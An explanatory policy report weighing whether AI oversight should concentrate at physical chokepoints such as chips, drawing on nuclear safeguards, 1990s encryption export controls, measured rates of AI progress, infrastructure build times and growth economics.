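# Where to Concentrate AI Oversight When Digital and Physical Domains Change at Different Speeds

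## What is a physical chokepoint, and why might oversight gather there?

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the inspections, licences, tests and reporting rules that governments, companies and independent bodies use to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Overseers have limited staff and legal powers, so they have to choose where to use them. One proposal is to use them at physical chokepoints. A physical chokepoint is a material input or facility that an activity needs and few suppliers provide, so somebody can watch or withhold it. The advanced chips that AI runs on are the standard example.

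Two projects might use the same AI model. In one, a security researcher asks the model to find a flaw in a widely used program. The model reads the code, writes inputs that might make the program fail, and runs them until one works. The result is a file describing the flaw, and all the work happens on computers. In the other, a drug company asks the model for a new medicine. The model may propose a promising molecule just as quickly, but then chemists have to make it, biologists have to test it in cells and animals, doctors have to give it to volunteers and wait, and a regulator has to approve it. A much better model would speed up the proposal but do far less to shorten the years of work that follow.

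The flaw-finding project belongs to the digital domain, which covers activity that people or AI systems can complete on computers alone, such as programming, hacking, mathematics or online persuasion. The medicine belongs to the physically gated domain, which covers activity that requires a slower step in the material world or an official approval. Harmful projects divide the same way, since someone can steal data using only computers but eventually needs materials to make weapons.

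The gates are slow for different reasons. Some depend on processes that take time, such as cell division or building a chip factory, and extra money speeds these up only a little. Others have limited capacity, so only so much work can happen at once, even though each unit may be quick. Electric power, chip packaging and shipping space are examples, and investment expands them after a delay. A third group requires licences or permits, which a government can speed up or abolish by changing a rule. One project often faces several gates at once. For example, builders of AI data centres, which can cover several football fields and cost several billion dollars, must obtain both permits and an allocation of power (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

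A slow step is useful to oversight as a chokepoint only if few people control it. Bread dough rises slowly, but it does so in millions of kitchens, too many to inspect.

### Compute and the models it produces

Compute is the computing work that chips do, or the chips themselves. Engineers usually measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training builds an AI model by having chips process enormous quantities of text or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a question. Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute in one concentrated effort, typically on tens of thousands of advanced chips. Running a single copy takes little, although a company that serves millions of customers needs large data centres for inference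 too.

Training produces a model's weights, which are numbers stored in a file, and anyone with the file can copy them. Anybody can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take them back afterwards. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would be in much the same position. Either way, the new holder skips the cost of training, so scarce chips limit building a leading model much more than running one copy of an existing one.

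### Six tests for a place to put oversight

Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI.

Inspectors can detect large data centres because they give off a lot of heat and use a lot of power, and most are visible in satellite images. An owner might still hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and inspectors cannot tell from an image of the building which model is running inside.

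Anyone who needs computing power must either possess chips or rent them, and whoever holds a chip can cut off everyone else's access to it. Two users also cannot have the same computing power at the same time. Data and algorithms are harder to withhold once published, because copies of a paper or dataset spread at almost no cost, even if the author later deletes the original.

Regulators can measure computing power by counting chips and rating each by its operations per second, its memory and the speed of its links to other chips. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with talent, which has no good unit of measurement.

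And few firms supply it. When the group wrote, one company, Taiwan's TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML made the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC relied on to print circuits onto silicon. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. New suppliers cannot appear quickly, since ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

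The group's own scorecard rates compute "high" on all four properties. Data, algorithms and trained models rate "low" for detectability, and trained models are also hard to count. The group is arguing for compute governance, and it admits that its focus on the most compute-hungry kind of AI skews the result. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still gives the first three properties as the basis for governing compute, but warns that the period in which so few firms make the chips is ending.

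Something could have all four properties and still be a poor place for oversight, so it must also pass two more tests. One is that there is no easy way around it. If people can reach the same end without the controlled item, even perfect records of that item achieve little. Sastry and colleagues concede that compute has this weakness, since someone with moderate expertise can use released model weights to bypass the compute needed for training.

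The other test is whether the response window is long enough. This window is the time between the first detectable sign of a harmful act and the harm itself. In that time, somebody has to notice the sign, work out what it means, get authority to act, and act. An alarm that always sounds ten minutes before the harm is of no use to a government that needs a week to respond.

### Fissile material

Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that undergoes the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon, is difficult to produce. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains that uranium for weapons must be mined, processed and enriched (to raise the share of the isotope uranium-235), while plutonium requires a reactor and then reprocessing of the spent fuel. The need for knowledge is a weaker barrier than the need for material. Sastry and colleagues point to historical cases in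 which access to information about weapon design was often not enough for a country to build a bomb.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, runs a system based largely on accounting for nuclear material. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites. Its unit of account is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a nuclear explosive might be made. Its safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235).

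The agency then estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into metal weapon parts, on the cautious assumption that the state has already built and tested everything else. Highly enriched uranium or plutonium in metal form would take 7 to 10 days, compounds such as oxides 1 to 3 weeks, irradiated fuel 1 to 3 months, and low-enriched uranium 3 to 12 months. The agency uses these estimates to help decide how often inspectors visit, so the inspection schedule builds in time to respond.

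The window may not be long enough. For unirradiated material that a weapon could use directly, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within one month. Cochran (2005) objected in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that conversion may take less than a month, and that a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg. Moore adds that if the IAEA adopted the lower figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, on a budget that is already too small.

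Uranium is still easy to weigh, but Iran shows how much the accounting depends on inspectors having access to it. The agency stopped its inspections there in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) put the country's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kg on the day the attacks began. That stock contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or some ten significant quantities. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States and three European powers complained that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched stock for a year and a half. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at one undamaged power plant. Inspectors have also never examined an enrichment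 plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Even so, the overall record is respectable. Sastry and colleagues partly credit the nuclear controls for the slow spread of nuclear weapons and the absence of nuclear terrorism, but note that North Korea built up its programme partly through illegal supply networks.

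### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can recover it. American intelligence agencies listened to foreign communications, so they did not want strong encryption to spread. The government tried to prevent this mainly through export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or services abroad. According to the think tank New America, the law treated encryption tools as munitions until 1996, and many companies either sold weakened versions abroad or stayed out of foreign markets.

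*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes how this worked and then stopped working. In the 1970s the US government sought legal control over cryptographic research and publication, and failed. It had much more success controlling products. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and building and maintaining a separate, stronger version for domestic customers was expensive, so export rules weakened encryption inside the United States too. In 1992 officials agreed to streamline approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. The key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the work of guessing it. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month.

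Around then the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before dropping the case. MIT Press, meanwhile, published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface chosen so that a scanner could turn it back into a working file, and the government did not challenge it. Foreign firms were also filling the gap. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that development outside the United States was continuing and had spread to more countries.

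The government relaxed its encryption export controls in stages. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* lists looser rules in 1998, a promise in September 1999 to allow exports of encryption with keys of any length to most users after a technical review, and new regulations in January 2000. Diffie and Landau attribute the change mainly to the internet, which created demand for encryption and made information harder to contain, and to open-source software, which scattered groups of volunteers wrote and posted for anyone to use.

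| Test | Fissile material | Encryption software in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors detect it? | Mostly, at sites they can enter | Rarely; it travels as an ordinary file, or even a book |
| Can its holder withhold it? | Yes | Only until someone publishes the code |
| Can regulators count it? | Yes, by weight and enrichment | Key length, yes; copies, no |
| Do few suppliers provide it? | Yes, with some illicit trade | At first; fewer barriers each year |
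| Is there no cheap way round? | None known | Foreign products and free code |
| Is the response window long enough? | Days to a year; doubtful at the short end | No; copies spread before officials can act |

The table's contrast between physical and digital goods is not absolute. Diffie and Landau judge that American encryption policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. For most of that time, encryption was a military business with a small number of manufacturers, so a licensing office knew whom to deal with. Control failed once people with no company behind them could write the software and give it away. The government had relied on a shortage of suppliers. Physical goods tend to keep suppliers scarce for longer, because a factory is harder to copy than a file, but a digital product can also have few suppliers for a while.

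Compute resembles uranium in some respects and encryption in others. Its supply is more concentrated than uranium's. Sastry and colleagues cite between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the main nuclear export list, but only one company for some steps in chipmaking. However, chips are harder for customs officers to find because they give off no radiation. Unlike a bomb programme, AI training also produces a file, the model's weights, and anyone who downloads it has the finished product.

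### The chokepoint thesis and its two rivals

This history is meant to support the thesis that leverage over dangerous uses of AI lies mainly at physical chokepoints. Its supporters reason that software and knowledge are too easy to copy for controls on them to hold, and that AI makes both cheaper to produce. Many of the gravest harms still require a physical step, as does building the most capable models. At that step, an overseer has few parties to deal with, something to count, and some time to act. This explains the interest in export controls on AI chips and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

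Lennart Heim, a lead author of the compute paper, gave an early, plain version of the case in Wiblin's GPT-4-era interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. He estimated that fewer than 100 actors in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for months at a stretch. An overseer could keep a register of everyone with more than 5,000 chips. It could also work through the companies that rent chips out over the cloud, because a cloud company, unlike a seller who has shipped chips abroad, can cut off a customer at any moment.

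A rival view would govern AI models and the companies that make them. On this view, the danger comes from what a model can do, and its developer is best placed to test for that, guard the weights and decide who gets access. The European Union's AI Act partly takes this approach. Ansari explains that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act uses compute only to identify which models these duties apply to. Britain instead relies on developers agreeing to let its AI Security Institute test models before release.

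People who hold the remaining view would concentrate on society's defences because they expect dangerous abilities to spread whatever anyone does at the chip factory or the AI company. Wiblin and Heim reach this view by considering how the chokepoint thesis would hold up over time. If better methods eventually let people train powerful models on home computers, tracking chips would become impractical and invasive, and protection would have to come from defenders with better AI than the attackers. Neither finds this comforting, because the defending systems might have to act too fast for people to take part. Sastry and colleagues also expect controls on compute to weaken as hardware and methods improve, and they want society to use the time those controls provide to build defences.

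## How much faster is AI changing digital work than physical work?

The case for physical chokepoints assumes that AI speeds up work on computers far more than work with materials. No study measures both on the same scale. Researchers mostly measure digital progress by its growth rate, such as how long an ability takes to double, while builders and drug companies count the years a job takes. The digital figures are also newer. Most date from autumn 2026, while several of the physical ones are at least a year old.

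### How well OpenAI's models predict code

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text and code. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model does this on material it has not seen. If the model gave the token that came next a probability p, its loss on that token is −log p. Researchers average this loss over the whole sample and also call the result log-perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 and, in natural logarithms, a loss of about 0.69.

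AI companies rarely publish their pretraining losses, which measure how poorly their models predict text. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, hoping that developers would adopt perplexity as a shared measure. The figures cover 13 models since 2022's GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the data, excluding an unreleased model. It finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before that date and has fallen by about 14% a year since.

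That does not mean AI systems are becoming useful seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same loss, yet o3 scored 149 on a measure of general capability and GPT-4o scored 127.

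AI still progressed rapidly during the slow stretch before 2026, but mostly in ways that did not lower loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all of OpenAI's gains in between came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. The sevenfold ratio therefore compares the new pace with a baseline that excludes most of these gains. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that even among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, and so no difference in loss, capability scores rose about half as fast as the best open-weight models' scores did.

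The cause of the break in February is also disputed. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. A company catching up can move very fast for a few months and then slow down. The sample of code used for the measurement is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Loss at OpenAI probably did start to fall much faster in 2026, but nine months of data from one company cannot show whether it will continue to do so.

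Broader measures show a smaller acceleration. METR spent several months inside Anthropic investigating how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the general capability of Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. The public version of METR's report omits most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on other measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

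### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models decide which experiment to run next and draw the right conclusion from it, a narrower skill that matters a good deal for research. The test had eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as selecting training data or modelling people's preferences. The model under test could not write or run the experiments' code, so it described each experiment in words to a second AI system, the same one every time, which wrote the code, ran it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reported the result. An attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

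For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They had the same limits and coding system, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two of them tried each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard.

The main measure compares the computing time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score, which is the final score of whichever did worse. It is the expert's chip hours divided by the model's, so a model that needs 20 hours where the expert needed 40 has a ratio of 2. Across models released since 2023, this ratio doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached a ratio of 2.3 at about a thirtieth of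 the experts' cost. The interval for its ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results vary so much between problems.

The rate is far slower if one scores the same attempts only on the quality of the final answer and ignores computing time. That score has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant break. Models now find a good answer much sooner than they did a year ago, but the quality of their final answers is improving at the same pace as before. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model sort 540 of the final submissions by originality. It found no component that was new to the research literature in any of them, or in the human experts' submissions.

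TasteVal comes close to measuring digital work without bottlenecks. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes, one chip is enough, and nobody has to persuade a colleague or wait for a delivery. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so models had to work out for themselves whether they were making progress. The ratio roughly halved for both models they tried, although four problems are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. They did not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. On the other hand, they made little effort to get the best out of the models, which might have done considerably better with a budget as large as the experts'.

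### Two factoring records in 16 days

RSA is a widely used encryption method whose public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who can find the two primes can read the messages. Researchers compete to find the primes for a set of public challenge numbers, and they can check a result with one multiplication.

The public record for factoring an RSA number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu, who had worked with the AI coding agent Devin, announced the factors of an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of an 896-bit number, found with Anthropic's Claude on 19 September. The record thus rose by 33 bits after six years and by another 34 bits 16 days later.

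Neither record required a new mathematical method. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), which also run AI. The computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running day and night. Weis could start quickly because the GPUs were already there and idle (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). AI supplied the programming effort that had been lacking, and the hardware then determined how long the job took.

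The dates make the change look somewhat bigger than it is. The prizes for these numbers ended in 2007, so few people were trying very hard, and nobody knows how long a determined human team would have needed. The pace also won't carry over to the keys in common use. By the standard estimate for the number field sieve, the best publicly known method on ordinary computers, factoring an 896-bit number takes six to seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one. Factoring the common 2,048-bit key takes tens of billions of times as much work as factoring an 896-bit number. Ivezic judged in September that such keys were still out of reach.

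### Building, connecting and testing

An advanced chip factory takes years to build. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, found that chip factories built worldwide between 1990 and 2020 took a little under two years on average from the start of construction to production. In the United States, the average for the 2010s was about two and a half years. The most advanced factories can take longer. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and started high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years later. Installing and adjusting the machines takes up much of that time, and the machines have long waiting lists.

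Electrical equipment is scarce too. Transformers change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances or enter a building safely. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, compared with around 50 weeks for transformers in 2021. S&P Global reported in May 2025 that American buyers were waiting up to seven years for the gas turbines that drive many new power stations. Only a few manufacturers make large turbines, and they have been cautious about adding capacity. Data centres are among the buyers of both transformers and turbines, so AI has so far helped lengthen the waits.

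Connecting to the grid also adds delay. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) found that a typical American power plant completed in 2023 took nearly five years, including construction, to go from requesting a connection to operating commercially, up from less than two years for one completed in 2008. These figures cover plants that supply power. Data centres that draw power go through a separate process, which varies widely between utilities and may involve a local vote.

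These delays affect how fast AI's physical infrastructure can grow. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, 2026). In November 2026 the agency projected that they would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies (*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, Asianet Newsable, 2026). At that rate, electricity use would double in just under five years, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. The agency says growth is limited by slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Computing power will grow faster than electricity use because each new generation of chips does more work per unit of energy.

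Drug development is slow mainly because trials in people take years. The trade association BIO's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021) found that a successful drug took 10.5 years on average from its first trial in people to approval. The three phases of trials took about 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years, and regulatory review took 1.3 years, so even an instant decision by the regulator would remove only an eighth of the total. These drugs went through trials before today's AI existed, so we can't tell from these figures whether AI has shortened the process since. Companies can shorten it at great expense. In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech took their Covid-19 vaccine from first human trial to emergency authorisation in under eight months by overlapping the phases and manufacturing doses before the results were in. The high infection rate also helped, because the main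 trial could finish only after enough volunteers had fallen ill.

Some scientists already notice the difference in speed between digital and physical work in their own jobs. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The study concludes that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

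This is the most direct evidence that faster digital work creates a backlog at a slower step, but it rests on scientists' own impressions. Some of the added backlog may be weaker ideas that scientists would not have written down before. Some hypotheses may also be waiting for computer time or a colleague's attention rather than laboratory work. A quarter of the scientists said their backlog was shrinking, so testing is keeping up in some fields.

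### The rates side by side

| Activity | Doubling or completion time | Gate that sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss | No doubling time; 0.156 a year since February 2026, 0.022 before | Computing power and training methods |
| Efficiency of AI models at choosing experiments | Doubles every 3.0 months | Almost none, by design |
| Quality of the same models' final answers | Doubles every 14.6 months | Almost none, by design |
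| Factoring an 896-bit number | 10 days of computing | Number of GPUs available |
| Electricity use of data centres | Doubles in just under 5 years (projected) | Grid connections, power equipment, chip packaging and memory |
| Chip factory | 2 to 3.5 years | Construction and installation of machines |
| Large power transformer | About 2.5 years from order | Manufacturing capacity |
| Gas turbine | Up to 7 years from order | Manufacturing capacity |
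| New American power plant, from connection request to operation | Nearly 5 years | Grid studies and upgrades, construction |
| New drug, from first human trial to approval | 10.5 years | Recruiting and following patients, regulatory review |

One way to compare the two speeds is to estimate how far AI would advance during one physical job, since a doubling time and a completion time are different kinds of quantity and their ratio would not show how much faster digital work is changing. Suppose a company orders a transformer and waits 128 weeks. If efficiency at choosing experiments kept doubling every 3.0 months, it would double almost ten times before the transformer arrived, a gain of about 900-fold. If the quality of final answers kept doubling every 14.6 months, it would rise about fourfold. Both trends come from the same experiment and may well not last that long. The gap between digital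 and physical work is large on either measure, but its size depends heavily on which measure is used.

Growth can also be rapid even when each project takes a long time to complete. A hundred factories that each take three years to build could all open in the same month, giving an overseer a hundred new places to visit.

### Where the division blurs

People slow down a good deal of digital work. METR's *Notes* (2026) reports that maintainers of real software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes in METR's sample, even though the changes had passed automated tests. In the same collection, Thomas Kwa notes that contributors at Anthropic were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI, and infers that coding agents plausibly make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That gain is well below eightfold because the extra code is worth less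 than the code people would have written first.

Digital research also has a physical limit, because it needs chips. Cotra roughly estimates that AI would have to make research work at Anthropic ten times as fast today to double the company's overall pace of progress. That progress comes from better methods multiplied by more computing power. Faster research improves only the methods, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. But researchers must test new methods on chips. If labour and computing power matter equally in that testing, output grows with the square root of labour, so the researchers' work has to go four to nine times as fast. Cotra's estimate is higher because the easy ideas run out sooner at this pace. Staff at Anthropic informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

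Other work concerns the physical world but can improve without any new physical step, and weather forecasting is the clearest case. Satellites, buoys and aircraft already collect the observations, so a better program improves forecasts the day a weather service installs it. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools. The extra day is valuable because evacuations still take about as long as they did before.

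## Does a slow physical step hold back harm as well as benefit?

Suppose a project takes ten months, six on computers and then four in a laboratory. If AI makes the digital part ten times as fast, the total falls to 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 months, which makes the whole project a little over twice as fast. Another tenfold gain would save about 16 days, and no digital speed-up can bring the total below four months. Laboratory work originally took 40% of the time and now takes 87%, and halving it would save two months.

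This arithmetic assumes that the laboratory work still takes four months. If a better model chose experiments well enough to make half of them unnecessary, the project would take 2.6 months. The laboratory work could also take longer if AI produced so many promising ideas that they had to wait for bench space. How much a physical step holds a project back therefore depends on how far thought can replace physical work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

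### Output when intelligence is plentiful

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, the AI researcher Kording and the economist Marinescu (2025) divide the economy into physical output, P, and intelligence output, I. Intelligence output comes from work that people or machines can do virtually. Work that requires a person or machine to be present counts as physical, even if it takes a lot of thought, as surgery and classroom teaching do. They reason that intelligence makes physical equipment less wasteful, and waste can't fall below zero. For example, an excavator with a perfect plan can still move only a limited amount of earth in an hour.

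They combine the two in a standard formula for total output, Y:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight on physical output, between 0 and 1, and ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how readily producers swap one input for the other. At an elasticity of 0.5, producers use about 0.5% more intelligence per unit of physical output when the relative price of intelligence falls by 1%.

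With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 2PI/(P + I). With equal weights and an elasticity of 1, it becomes the square root of P times I. Holding P at 1 and raising only I gives very different results:

| Intelligence output | Total output at elasticity 0.5 | Total output at elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 31.6 |

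Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output, but the ceiling can be so high that it hardly matters. With equal weights, it is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 512 at 0.9. At an elasticity of 1, output has no ceiling, although each further gain takes more and more intelligence.

Kording and Marinescu's argument that output has a ceiling is much stronger than any estimate of how high that ceiling is. Their baseline uses an elasticity of 0.6 and a weight of 0.20 on physical output. If P and I both start at 1, output can then grow about elevenfold before it levels off, but equal weights would allow less than threefold growth. They know of no direct estimate of how easily intelligence replaces physical output, so they borrow the elasticity between capital and labour in American manufacturing. They chose the 0.20 weight to illustrate a pattern in which wages rise and then fall.

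They also simulate very fast AI growth, in which the stock of AI doubles every six months and AI takes over every intelligence task over five years. Physical equipment and the number of workers stay fixed, which limits output, so wages rise quickly and then level off. In another run, with an elasticity of 1.33 and AI doubling every two years, wages fall before AI has taken over all the intelligence tasks and then grow without limit afterwards.

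As historical evidence for a ceiling, Kording and Marinescu point out that information technology never added more than about one percentage point to annual growth, even at its height in the 1990s and 2000s, when computers were rapidly getting cheaper. A ceiling would explain that, but so would firms taking decades to learn how to use computers. The simulation also holds physical capacity fixed. If robots begin to build more robots, both P and the ceiling rise.

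### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, reach a similar conclusion using many tasks instead of two sectors. Production needs every task, so the scarcest one, which economists call a weak link, limits total output. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) traces the idea to Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A failed seal could destroy the shuttle even if every other part worked perfectly.

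Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy and the elasticity is σ, output grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 1, so unlimited free software would multiply GDP by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. At the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is under 1%. Even unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than a fifth at that elasticity.

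Results like these depend heavily on the elasticity. Conversable Economist reports a calculation from Jones's later journal article in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by 19%, which fits an elasticity of 0.2. Under the same formula, GDP would rise by 35% at an elasticity of 0.3 and double at 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti have some evidence for a low figure. Since 2000 the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share would have risen as computers became cheaper.

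The 2% figure also covers only the jobs that software does today and leaves out anything that people might invent with unlimited software. To include invention, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation also speeds up the production of ideas. If automation continues at its historical pace, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, annual growth approaches 10% by 2040 and then explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

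Critics object to any projection of the future from past automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that the simulations draw on four decades or more of data and give little weight to what AI has done in the last few years. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks, but real inventors would focus on the bottlenecks, where there is more money to be made. The model also doesn't separate AI that improves AI from other inventions.

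The blogger Bayesian Investor thinks machines will do physical work much sooner than Jones and Tonetti expect. He or she predicts robots that can do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case in a newer version of the simulation. On this view, the elasticity matters much less once human labour is no longer the weak link, though other limits, such as energy, would remain.

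The objection about data is good. Jones and Tonetti's figures end between 2017 and 2023, and they asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks businesses had automated in each decade. Halving the rate of automation ChatGPT reported lowers their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year.

The forecast for robots is less certain because it extends a trend in cognitive tasks to physical ones. Strong incentives also don't always remove a bottleneck quickly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford, Jones (2026) gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the US government held a race for them in 2005.

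Better forecasts of AI progress would not settle the argument. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will progress. Jones, in a passage Kling (2026) quotes in *AI links, 8/21/2026*, calls the perspective "inherently speculative" and expects it to prove wrong in many respects.

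### Why harm can arrive first

Both sides of that dispute are talking about production, where producers have to complete every step. In an essay with the same title as the talk, Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks", because an attacker can do great damage by breaking a single link. Jones gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

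Kording and Marinescu's formula can be used to compare gains and losses, although they don't use it that way. If physical output (P) and intelligence output (I) both start at 1 and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, multiplying intelligence output by ten raises total output by 82%, and dividing it by ten cuts total output by 82%. At an elasticity of 1, the same changes produce a gain of 216% and a loss of 68%. When inputs are harder to substitute for each other, an economy gains less from an increase in one of them and loses more from a decrease.

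Software is the extreme case. Unlimited software adds about 2% to output, but losing everything software does would reduce output to zero in Jones and Tonetti's model, because production needs every task. A real economy would do better for a while, since hospitals can go back to paper and shops can take cash. But the disruption when an airline's booking system fails shows that the system is worth more than the airline spends on software.

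Attackers can also choose the easiest method, while producers have to complete every step. A carmaker needs the engine, the brakes and the paint, but someone who wants to stop the car factory needs only one method that works. The producer's time is the sum of all the steps, and the attacker's is the time the fastest available route takes. An article on interest.co.nz, a New Zealand financial news site, applies this to hacking. A hacker needs to find only one flaw, and even a very capable AI working for the defenders probably won't find them all. The attack can start at once, while institutions take longer to respond.

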